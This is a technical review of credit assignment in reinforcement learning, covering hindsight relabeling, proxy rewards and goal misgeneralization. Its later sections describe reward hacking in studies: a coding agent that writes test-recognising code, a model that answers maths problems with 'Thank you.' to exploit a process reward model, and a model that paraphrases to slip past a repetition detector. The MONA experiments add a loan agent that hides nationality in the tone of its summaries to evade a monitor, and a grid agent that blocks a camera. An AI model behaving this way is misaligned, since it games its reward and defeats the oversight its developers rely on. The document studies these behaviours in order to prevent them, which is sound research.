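*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) proposed an early correction for a different bias. HER stores an action as an example of how to reach $g'$, although the policy might never have chosen that action if $g'$ had been its goal. Lanka and Wu argue that HER therefore overestimates how likely the action is. To align the policy with the relabeled data, their method gives relabeled steps larger rewards than real ones, or smaller penalties when rewards are negative.

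This weighting sped up learning on two simulated tasks, reaching a target with an arm and turning a spinner with a finger. Reversing the weights slowed learning down. In some experiments, plain HER eventually caught up.

Larger hindsight rewards don't correct for luck and can make the problem worse. Suppose relabeled samples earn 2 and real ones 0.5, instead of 1 each, and four fifths of the samples for both routes are relabeled. The bridge's estimated value then rises from 16% to 25% above that of the certain route.

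Schramm and colleagues' method, USHER, targets survivorship bias directly. It mixes the hindsight goals with goals drawn at random from the whole goal space, without looking at how the episode ended, so that failures appear too. It then gives each sample a weight:

$$W = \frac{P(g'\mid s,a)}{\alpha\,P(g'\mid s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,P(g'\mid s')},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of goals drawn at random. Suppose half of the bridge's samples come from each source. Successes then make up 75% of the samples and get a weight of 0.67, while failures make up 25% and get a weight of 2. Each group contributes a total weight of 0.5, so the estimated value returns to the correct 0.5.

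In practice a network has to learn the probabilities in this formula, and the method needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations as HER. Schramm and colleagues also limit how far the weights can move from 1. Their best results came from a tight limit, which accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. These are the success rates in three tasks that involve chance:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
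| Throwing a ball with a 50% chance of wind | 55% | 75% |
| Simulated wheeled robot with an unreliable shortcut | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| The same task on a physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

When something blocked the shortcut, the robot trained with HER repeatedly drove into the obstacle, while the one trained with USHER hit it once and then went around. The physical experiment had only ten trials, too few to support a strong conclusion. On Andrychowicz and colleagues' arm tasks, which involve no randomness, USHER performed about as well as HER.

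Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, studied the imitation version of the problem. Their main target was Decision Transformer, which trains a network on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the current situation and the return over the rest of the episode. To use it, one specifies a high return and takes the action the network predicts.

In one example, a random policy chooses equally often between three actions. The first always gives a return of 1. The second is a gamble that returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third never returns 1. The gamble therefore accounts for a third of the episodes with a return of 1. A network trained on these episodes and conditioned on a return of 1 learns to gamble a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

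They prove that this kind of imitation reliably reaches a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome says nothing extra about the environment's luck. In symbols, for an outcome $z$,

$$P(s_t\mid \text{history}) = P(s_t\mid \text{history}, z).$$

Returns often fail this condition, and so do final states, the usual goals in relabeling. Repeating the process with fresh data does not always solve the problem. Paster and colleagues cite an earlier counterexample in which a similar method never converges.

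Their remedy, ESPER, groups recorded episodes by how the agent behaved. A second network predicts the environment's next state from the group label, and training penalizes labels that improve its predictions. (Mesnard and colleagues' hindsight baseline instead needs a summary that reveals the luck but not the action.) The policy then learns from each group's average return instead of each episode's own. At the river, the trips would fall into a bridge group with an average return of 0.5 and a ford group with an average of 0.9, and a policy given a target return of 0.9 would use the ford.

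ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 on the gambling task, where Decision Transformer earned −0.02. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer 0.57, and giving Decision Transformer twenty times as much data made no difference. Paster and colleagues tested only requests for a return, so these results don't show how well the remedy works for goals such as "box at this position".

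### What counts as an achieved goal

The mapping $m$ limits which outcomes a policy can learn to distinguish. In the arm experiments, the state included the position, rotation and speed of the box, but the goal was only its position. The policy therefore earns the same reward for every possible goal whether the box arrives upright or upside down. Training favors neither orientation unless one makes the target easier to reach. Relabeling can't add this distinction because the new goals come from the same mapping.

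Schramm and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to stop at a certain place. Its goal includes location and velocity but not details such as the orientation of each wheel. If the designer also left out velocity, the robot could meet the goal by driving through that place at full speed.

A goal can also include details that the robot can't control. If it specifies whether it is raining on arrival, the relabeled samples from wet days all show a successful arrival in the rain, as if the robot's route had helped cause the rain. The bias from luck therefore depends partly on the goal space, since each detail determined by chance is another outcome that relabeling can wrongly credit to the robot's actions.

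Hindsight relabeling teaches little in some goal spaces. A reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted the HER paper, worried that the method would rarely apply "without a tremendous amount of task insight". The reviewer's example was a robot that has to kick a ball into a goal. If the ball's position is the only outcome that counts as a goal, relabeling turns an episode in which the robot never touches the ball into a success at leaving the ball where it was, which almost any action achieves.

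Andrychowicz and colleagues had a similar difficulty with lifting. At first they had to start half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table.

The goal space may also affect which proxy a policy learns. The mouse's cheese, for example, is nearly always in the same corner. If goals are positions, a trip that ends in the middle of the maze becomes practice at reaching the middle, so the mouse learns to go to whatever position it is given as a goal. If goals are descriptions, and the labeling rule describes every trip to the corner as "reached the cheese", relabeling strengthens the link between the word "cheese" and the corner. This is an inference, and the arm experiments could not have shown such an effect because their targets appeared at random positions.

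### Relabeling for robots that follow instructions

When people give a robot its task in words, the algorithm can't read the achieved goal from a position. Another model has to describe what happened, and its descriptions replace the mapping $m$.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method adds relabeling to GRPO. When most attempts in a group fail, it prompts a vision-language model with a video of one failure to write an instruction that the robot did carry out, or to output that the robot did nothing meaningful. The vision-language model then evaluates every attempt in the group against the new instruction, and the policy trains on both the original and the new task.

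In one example, the robot had to close a microwave and at first never succeeded. The relabeled instructions included putting a mug inside and pulling the door open. The success rate stayed at zero with GRPO alone but reached 60% within 60 training steps when relabeling was added. Opening the door is the opposite of the intended task, so the gain must come from skills the two tasks share, such as finding and moving the door.

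On simulated tasks with familiar scenes but changed instructions, relabeling matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth of the attempts. On a physical arm, it raised the success rate from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. A robot that repeats what it first learned in a scene would fail these tasks, so they test whether it follows the instruction. But the robot also trained on the changed instructions, so the results measure how fast it learns a new instruction rather than how it handles one it has never practised.

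Judging the whole group should also limit survivorship bias. Suppose an outcome happens by luck half the time, and the algorithm chooses it as the new task because one of eight attempts produced it. On average, 56% of the group will have succeeded, close to the true rate of 50%. With HER, every relabeled sample would be a success.

The method has another source of bias. The robot was following a different instruction when it acted, and Xu and colleagues need to correct for this. The exact correction multiplies the probability ratios for all the steps so far, but its median value was about two trillionths, too small to learn from. They instead use only the ratio for the current step, which ignores how the original instruction led the robot into that situation.

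### Relabeling for language agents

Some methods for language agents store relabeled experience as text and leave the model's weights unchanged. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) goes further than HER by rewriting the actions as well as the goal. In one case, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. The model wrote a short plan for fetching the star, which the agent could use if a later task required it.

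In a grid world, this raised the average reward by 80% over an agent without such a memory. On a task that involved asking simulated colleagues for information, the method was slightly less accurate than a simpler one in which the agent writes notes on its mistakes. A rewritten plan describes events that never happened, so it may not work. When Hu and colleagues tested 40 of these plans, 34 succeeded, and only two of the six failures came from impossible steps.

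*Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) describes a method that builds a written knowledge base from successful and failed runs. Relabeling raised the share of successes from 50% to about 66% and improved results on all its benchmarks. The agent also carries out the relabeled task again, so if it first succeeded by chance, it may fail the second time.

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, does change the weights. The method takes failed runs by a language agent, asks one model to write a request that the run would have satisfied, and has a second model check the match. Ding applied it to 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and 2,144 passed the checks. These are the success rates of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on tasks kept out of training:

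| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failed runs with their original requests | 13.9% |
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| Relabeling with random requests | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Random requests still did better than successful runs alone, so part of the gain doesn't depend on accurate labels, though most of it does. Human raters judged 97% of a sample of the accepted labels valid.

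The main risk to the acquired goal is that the new requests leave out conditions the user set. In one of Ding's two worked examples, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open on Sundays after 9 pm and had vegan menus. No such restaurant had a star, so the agent found a highly rated one instead. The new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and it omitted the star and the opening hours.

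This doesn't necessarily teach the agent to ignore conditions, because the new request leaves out the conditions that the agent failed to meet. Ding also adds a training step that makes the run more likely under the new request than under the original one, which should discourage the agent from offering a substitute when the user has set a condition. Without this step, the success rate fell from 26.5% to 24.0%.

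That step assumes that the run failed at the original request. In the other worked example, a user wanted a list of a software project's open issues that had not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, saw that 8 were recent, and answered that none were out of date. By the run's own counts, the other three were not recent, so the answer was probably wrong. Ding, however, attributes the failure to there being no issues that met the condition. If that is true, the agent's answer was right, and the extra step trains the model against a correct report. The new request asked for all the open issues, and both models accepted the run as a success although its final summary covered only eight of them.

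Ding's success rates don't distinguish an agent that tries to meet a condition and fails from one that has learned to disregard it. Testing with impossible requests would. An experimenter could ask both the original and the relabeled model for a starred restaurant in a city that has none, then count how often each answers that there are none and how often it recommends an unstarred restaurant as if it met the request.

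## Proxy exploitation when the reward is flawed

Counterfactual credit measures how much an action changes the reward. If the reward is only a proxy for what the designer wants, even perfectly accurate credit reinforces whatever raises the proxy, including behaviour the designer would reject. More accurate credit helps when an unwanted behaviour merely coincided with the reward, but if the behaviour caused the reward, the designer has to change the reward or which rewards count towards an action.

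### Exact credit for a proxy

Write the training reward as $\hat R = R + E$, where $R$ is the reward the designer intended and $E$ is the error. For any given policy, expected returns add up, so advantages do too:

$$A^{\hat R}(s,a) = A^{R}(s,a) + A^{E}(s,a).$$

An exact credit method computes the left-hand side. The training reward does not separate the two terms on the right, so an action that exploits the error gets full credit for doing so.

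Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if its program passes a set of tests. It can attempt a real solution, which works 60% of the time, or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The second option always passes and never solves the task. If the agent currently cheats 10% of the time, the exact credits are:

| | Passes the tests | Solves the task | Credit, test reward | Credit, intended reward |
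|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 60% | 60% | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Code that recognises the tests | 100% | 0% | +0.36 | −0.54 |

An executed counterfactual would show the same gap of 0.4 in favour of cheating, and more runs would only make the estimate more precise. A noisier method might take longer to find the cheat, so reducing noise could speed up exploitation of a flawed reward. This last point is an inference, and testing it would require an experiment that varied the noise while keeping the flawed reward fixed.

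### Behaviour rewarded only by association

Suppose the agent often adds a comment claiming that it has checked every case. The comment doesn't affect the tests, but it appears in many programs that pass. Under REINFORCE, adding it may become a habit by chance, like pressing the button in front of the automatic door, while exact counterfactual credit for it is zero. But if a grader reads the comment and raises the score because of it, the comment affects the reward, and exact credit reinforces it.

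*VICT* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studies a similar problem in WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that meets a list of requirements. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so a careful search is penalized if the agent then buys the wrong product. VICT splits the program that scores the purchase into its separate checks, such as category and price. It then adds credit or blame only to actions that the log links to one of those checks, such as opening a page that shows a required attribute. The final reward stays the same.

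A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model met every requirement in 66.1% of tasks when trained with GRPO and 83.6% when trained with VICT. Scrambling the links between actions and checks lowered VICT's success rate to 67.3%, so most of the gain depended on crediting the right actions. The trained agents waited to buy until they had seen the required attributes, instead of buying a similar product after the first relevant search.

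A logged link between an action and a check doesn't prove that the action was necessary. VICT also adds its extra credit to the usual advantage, so the best policy may not remain the best. WebShop's scoring program checked the listed requirements, but if it had ignored price, VICT would have had no price check to link to any action.

### Summed step scores

A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution, which gives the learner more feedback than a single score at the end. These scores are a proxy, because a step can look good without bringing the solution closer to an answer.

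Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human judgements of steps in mathematics solutions. It was slightly better than earlier models at finding the first error in a solution. They then used it to train Qwen2.5 models and compared two ways of turning its scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$ into credit. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$, before subtracting a baseline, is

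$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i\ge t} r_i, \qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

In practice, they approximated the minimum with a weighted sum that gives low scores the most weight.

One response from training shows the difference. The question was about rotating a complex number. The model planned in the first three steps and calculated in the other six, making several mistakes:

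| Step | Score | Summed credit | Approximate-minimum credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summed credit makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely. This credit is accurate given the objective, because the three planning steps score 2.71 on their own and the whole response scores 2.54. The model would have scored higher by stopping before it calculated anything. With the minimum instead of the sum, every step loses credit because the response contains errors, and the first wrong step loses the most.

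With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to produce reasoning without solving the problems. In one example, it listed seven stages for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never put in the numbers.

With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%. But at about step 270, the process scores began to climb while the share of correct answers fell sharply.

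### Answers with one step or none

Cheng and colleagues found a second exploit when they changed the baseline. For each step of a response, this version subtracted the average score per step, $\bar r$, in the other responses to the same question. With no discounting, the process credit for the start of a response with $n$ steps is then

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j - n\,\bar r,$$

where the $r_j$ are the weighted scores that approximate the minimum. Suppose two responses both total 0.6 and $\bar r$ is 0.1. A two-step response gets a credit of 0.4, while a six-step response gets 0. The response determines its own number of steps, so this baseline depends on the action it evaluates and changes the objective, much as GRPO's division by length does. Whenever $\bar r$ is positive, it charges a fee for every step.

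The model learned to avoid the per-step penalty by leaving out the blank lines that marked the end of each step, so the process reward model scored the entire response as one step. In one such response, the model misplaced the corners of a triangle and gave a length of $\sqrt{545}$, about 23, when the correct length was 30. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the same amount from every token's return, regardless of the number of steps. This is an ordinary baseline and does not change the objective.

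Around step 270, the model began to exploit the reward by answering mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response instead of a solution. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score cannot reflect that no solution follows. A harmless remark contains no mathematical error, so its lowest score is high. This happened in every experiment that relied on process scores alone. A more exact credit method would not have prevented it, because such responses do raise the lowest score.

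### Which changes altered the objective

Cheng and colleagues describe the sum and the minimum as two forms of credit assignment, but the two also define different objectives. The sum rewards a response for its total score and the minimum rewards it for the score of its worst step, so even a learner with unlimited data could end up with different policies under each. The delay from step 25 to step 270 is therefore good evidence for choosing a better objective, but weak evidence that better credit assignment prevents the exploitation of a fixed reward. Part of the delay may also come from scale, since summed scores grow with the number of steps in a response and the minimum does not.

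The rule that steps after the worst one get no credit changes only how credit is assigned, and when scores are positive, it can give more credit to a step that makes the response worse. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.5 and one step remains. If that step scores 0.3, it becomes the new worst step and gets a credit of 0.3. If it scores 0.9, the minimum stays at 0.5 and the step gets 0. With negative scores, as in the complex-number example, a new worst step gets negative credit, as it should.

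Other experiments in *Stop Summation* come closer to changing only how credit is assigned. With the reward held fixed, RLOO, GRPO, a critic and a method without a group baseline all performed similarly for the first 150 steps. The method without a group baseline later had a spike in its training curves.

Adding a different reward had a larger effect. Cheng and colleagues rewarded correct final answers on about 800 problems, a tenth of the training set. Combined with the minimum, this reward kept training stable and raised the average accuracy of the best saved model to 53.3%. A model rewarded only for correct answers, but on all the problems, reached 48.3%. Almost all of that 5-point lead comes from one benchmark of 40 problems, although two other models also did better with the combined reward. With summed scores, training still collapsed at step 25 despite the added reward.

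Rewards for correct answers can also be flawed. In a run with doubled process scores, the model began producing long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. Cheng and colleagues then gave no reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged. The model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the detector missed.

### A stricter reward with executed counterfactuals

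A correct answer is a proxy if the designer wants an answer backed by evidence. Suppose an agent remembers the answers to 80% of its questions, and an extra search finds the supporting passage 90% of the time. If the reward depends only on the answer, and the search doesn't change the answer, the exact credit for searching is 0. If the reward also requires the evidence, the credit is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The agent learns to gather evidence because the reward changed, and the credit method only has to measure how much the search raises the expected reward.

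Meng and colleagues trained agents with a reward of this kind. The agents answered questions that require facts from several passages, and earned a reward of 1 only if both the answer and the full set of cited evidence were right. Their method, PCCC-RL, executes counterfactuals for a random sample of decisions by restoring the state of the search tools and having the same frozen policy finish both branches.

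They compared PCCC-RL with a method that had the same access to replays but used them to train a model, whose predictions then served as credit. These are the results on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, averaged over eight training runs and given as percentages of all questions:

| Outcome | HotpotQA, comparison | HotpotQA, PCCC-RL | MuSiQue, comparison | MuSiQue, PCCC-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
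| Answer and evidence both right | 52.52 | 56.71 | 32.96 | 36.82 |
| Answer right, evidence incomplete | 11.05 | 7.76 | 11.08 | 9.36 |
| Answer right, other evidence errors | 8.51 | 8.37 | 7.16 | 8.19 |

PCCC-RL led by 4.19 points on HotpotQA and 3.86 on MuSiQue. Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to more complete chains of evidence. That explanation fits the HotpotQA results, where the share of correct answers barely changed but far fewer correct answers lacked evidence. On MuSiQue, PCCC-RL's share of correct answers was also 3.2 points higher, which accounts for most of its lead.

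The comparison method, PPO and GRPO all trained on the same strict reward, so these gaps reflect the credit method, not the reward. GRPO reached 49.30% on HotpotQA and 29.50% on MuSiQue. But Meng and colleagues did not report results for a version of PCCC-RL trained on answers alone, so the experiments don't show how much the strict reward contributed.

They did separate credit from another change to the objective. Most of their training runs included penalties for unsupported claims and for trying to read data reserved for the evaluator. On MuSiQue, they switched the counterfactual credit and the penalties on and off independently:

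| Training | Answer and evidence both right | Claims without support |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.14% | 17.30% |
| Counterfactual credit only | 36.15% | 14.05% |
| Penalties only | 31.03% | 9.59% |
| Both | 36.82% | 6.28% |

Credit assignment contributed most to raising the score the agents were trained to maximize. The penalties hardly affected that score, but they reduced unsupported claims more than twice as much as credit assignment did. This is some of the clearest evidence that better credit assignment and a better objective address different problems.

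PCCC-RL also needs accurate rewards to keep its advantage over the comparison method. When the experimenters corrupted 20% of the training labels, its score on MuSiQue fell from 36.82% to 30.21%, and its lead shrank from 3.86 points to 0.12. Two thirds of the corrupted labels marked failures as successes. If such errors fall at random, they mainly weaken the signal and don't give the agent a particular behaviour to exploit, so the experiment doesn't test reward hacking.

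### Blocking credit from later rewards

Some exploits take several steps, with one action setting up a reward that a later action collects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, prevent the later reward from crediting the earlier action. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Each action's credit is

$$c_t = r_t + r_t^{A},$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing the outcome.

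MONA deliberately changes the objective so that the agent ignores delayed consequences, and it relies on the overseer for foresight. Dr.Reinforce, the method that combined difference rewards with REINFORCE, ignored delayed consequences by accident. In the fire example, an agent trained with MONA would learn prevention only if the overseer approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, although it still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

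MONA was tested against ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on how many of those tests it passed.

Suppose varied and trivial tests both receive a reward of 1 for being correct, plus a second reward equal to the fraction of them the program passes. If the program passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones, and the two rewards have equal weight, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied tests with 1.7 and the trivial ones with 2. MONA credits both with 1, so training doesn't push the model toward either kind, and its existing habits affect which it writes.

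After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test was a list that was already in order, and the agent's program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program used Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more training reward, but the MONA agents' programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The starting point was unusual because the experimenters had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

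In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then decided whether to accept it, using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The experimenters built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for matching that decision and −1 for not matching it, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

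The ordinary agent scored higher than that without triggering the monitor. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then based its decisions on the tone of those descriptions. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in the applications, its reward fell sharply, which shows that nationality was causing its decisions. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change had almost no effect on it.

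The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode after the first box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in for a second reward. Ordinary training produced this behavior, but MONA did not. MONA also removed the exploit when training started from a policy that always used it. This suggests that MONA works by changing what training reinforces, and not only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

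### When approval comes from real outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more accurate source of approval for the loan summaries. They had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the resulting reward as the approval. The exploit returned, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded decision.

Methods that execute counterfactuals, such as C3 and PCCC-RL, obtain credit in much the same way. If the policy that completes the branches can reach a loophole in the reward, an action's measured effect includes its help in reaching that loophole. MONA protects against this by leaving that information out.

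A theorem in *MONA* implies the same limit. If the overseer's approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds a policy that is optimal for the original reward. So when that reward is flawed, approval that forecasts it perfectly brings the exploits back. To prevent this, the overseer's judgement of whether a plan looks good has to differ from the reward where the reward is wrong.

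Leaving out real outcomes has drawbacks. In the grid, an agent without any approval signal had to plan further ahead to complete the task, and planning too far ahead led it to the exploit. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. Experts at first thought the move was a mistake, and an overseer who shared their view would have disapproved of it. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

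MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that checks for its own test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

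## Whether better credit assignment can prevent goal misgeneralization

More accurate credit assignment cannot prevent goal misgeneralization when the intended goal and a proxy coincide in every training situation, because the credit is then the same whichever one the designer meant. It can help the learner distinguish the two if they differ in even a few training situations.

### CoinRun and other early experiments

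In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train agents on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin gave 10 points, the only reward, and ended the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end.

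The agents responded to the coin to some extent. They missed it less often than a policy that cannot see it, which would still reach it sometimes by chance.

When the coin's position was random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin much more reliably in the test, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. The reward and the learning algorithm stayed the same throughout.

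A second experiment was less encouraging. An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to the corner. The experimenters then let the cheese appear anywhere in an increasingly large region around that corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, so a proxy can survive in training even when it is often slightly wrong.

### The identical-credit argument

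A policy-gradient update depends on the situations the agent visited, the actions it took and the credit for each action. Suppose one designer wants the agent to get the coin, another wants it to reach the end of the level, and each rewards it for doing what they want. If the coin is always at the end during training, the agent receives the same reward at the same moment in every episode with either designer, so any method that computes credit from rewards assigns the same credits in both cases. With the same starting network and the same random events, training produces the same policy. When the coin moves, that policy cannot do what both designers wanted.

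Suppose an agent halfway along a level goes right or back with equal probability, and whatever it reaches ends the episode. The exact credits are:

| Level | Action | Credit if the coin earns 10 | Credit if the end earns 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end | Go right | +5 | +5 |
| Coin at the end | Go back | −5 | −5 |
| Coin behind the agent | Go right | −5 | +5 |
| Coin behind the agent | Go back | +5 | −5 |

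Only the levels with the coin behind the agent distinguish the two goals, and training never includes them.

Counterfactual credit does not solve this problem, because it varies the agent's action but not the level. In CoinRun, an executed counterfactual measures what the agent would have earned by going back, with the coin still at the end of the level. To separate the coin from the end of the level, a counterfactual would have to move the coin and keep the agent's behavior the same.

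Noise in credit assignment cannot systematically favour the intended goal either. It may lead the agent to pursue the coin in one training run and the wall in another, but its effect would be the same whether the designer wanted the agent to get the coin or reach the end.

The two rewards do not have to be equal for the problem to arise. In the non-distinguishing situations that Abdel Sadek and colleagues define, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Exact credit may then differ between the two rewards. But a policy that already pursues the proxy perfectly is optimal for the true reward too, so every action it takes has an advantage of zero, and its expected update is

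$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A^{R}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = 0.$$

Better estimates of the advantages only bring the actual update closer to zero.

### How the network breaks the tie

If credit does not settle which goal the policy acquires, the network and its starting point have to. A tiny policy with two features shows how. Let $x_{\text{coin}}$ and $x_{\text{wall}}$ be how strongly the picture on the screen activates each feature, and let the log-odds of going right be

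$$w_{\text{coin}}\,x_{\text{coin}} + w_{\text{wall}}\,x_{\text{wall}},$$

with both weights starting at zero. If the agent goes right with probability $p$, then after a step to the right with credit $c$, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\, c\,(1-p)\,x_i .$$

The credit $c$ multiplies the changes to the coin's and the wall's weights equally. Suppose the two always appear together, and the wall, being bigger on the screen, activates its feature three times as strongly as the coin activates its own. Then the wall's weight is always three times the coin's, whatever the credit method. The wall contributes nine times as much to the log-odds as the coin does, because both its weight and its activation are three times as large.

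If training stops when the log-odds of going right reach 5, the wall contributes 4.5 and the coin 0.5. The agent then goes right 99% of the time when only the wall is in view and 62% of the time when only the coin is. A better credit assignment method would reach 5 sooner, but with the same split.

Real networks are nonlinear, and their features change during training, so this is only a sketch. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal, that suit the network better, or that come up more often. In one of their experiments, agents in a maze earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

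It is less clear why training would favor simple goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, conjectures that a simple goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to reach one of them. The post reports no experiment. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

### Goals learned in sequence

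Brown and Young (2026) studied these tendencies on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents navigated small mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per environment.

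Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between two objects, but the choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, and used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. These predictions were right 89.7% of the time, which measures how coherent an agent's preferences are rather than how well one can predict them from its training.

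The agents' preferences usually depended more on shape than on colour. Agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first that the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

To predict preferences from training history, Brown and Young simulate learning with only ten variables, one for each colour and shape. Let $\phi$ mark the features of the current goal, $w$ hold the ten variables, and $S$ describe how readily the network learns each feature. The goal's value is $v = \phi\cdot Sw$. Training on it until its value reaches $v^\star$ changes the variables to approximately

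$$w' = w + \frac{v^\star - v}{\lVert S^\top\phi\rVert^2}\;S^\top\phi .$$

As an illustration, let $v^\star$ be 5, let every variable start at zero, and let $S$ be 2 for shapes and 1 for colours, with no confusion between features. The model then gives these values:

| Training | Cross | Red | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 4.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Black cross | 4 | 0 | 1 |
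| Black cross, then red cross | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

After learning to reach red crosses, the agent already values a black cross at 4 out of 5, so training on black crosses teaches it little, and "black" gains only 0.2. When it later chooses between a red ring and a black ring, it prefers the red one, even though it trained on black crosses more recently. If it trains on black crosses first, it prefers the black ring.

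The fitted model predicted preferences better than simpler alternatives. It also predicted the preferences of agents with two training stages when it was fitted only to agents with one. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

Every agent in the study used PPO and a convolutional network, and each training sequence used one random seed. The results therefore show what shapes acquired goals when the credit method is fixed. In the model, as in the two-feature policy, training on one goal changes the variables in a single direction, which depends on the goal's features and the network. If that is right, changing the credit method should change how fast an agent moves in that direction but leave its preferences much the same. Repeating the experiment with several credit methods would test this inference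 directly. Brown and Young suggest trying other algorithms, especially ones based on action values, such as deep Q-learning.

The preference for shape may not carry over to other tasks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape there.

### When a few situations separate the goals

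Goals and proxies rarely coincide perfectly in practice. A training set will usually contain some levels where the coin is not at the end, and the credit in those levels favours the coin. But a learner can do well overall while ignoring those levels.

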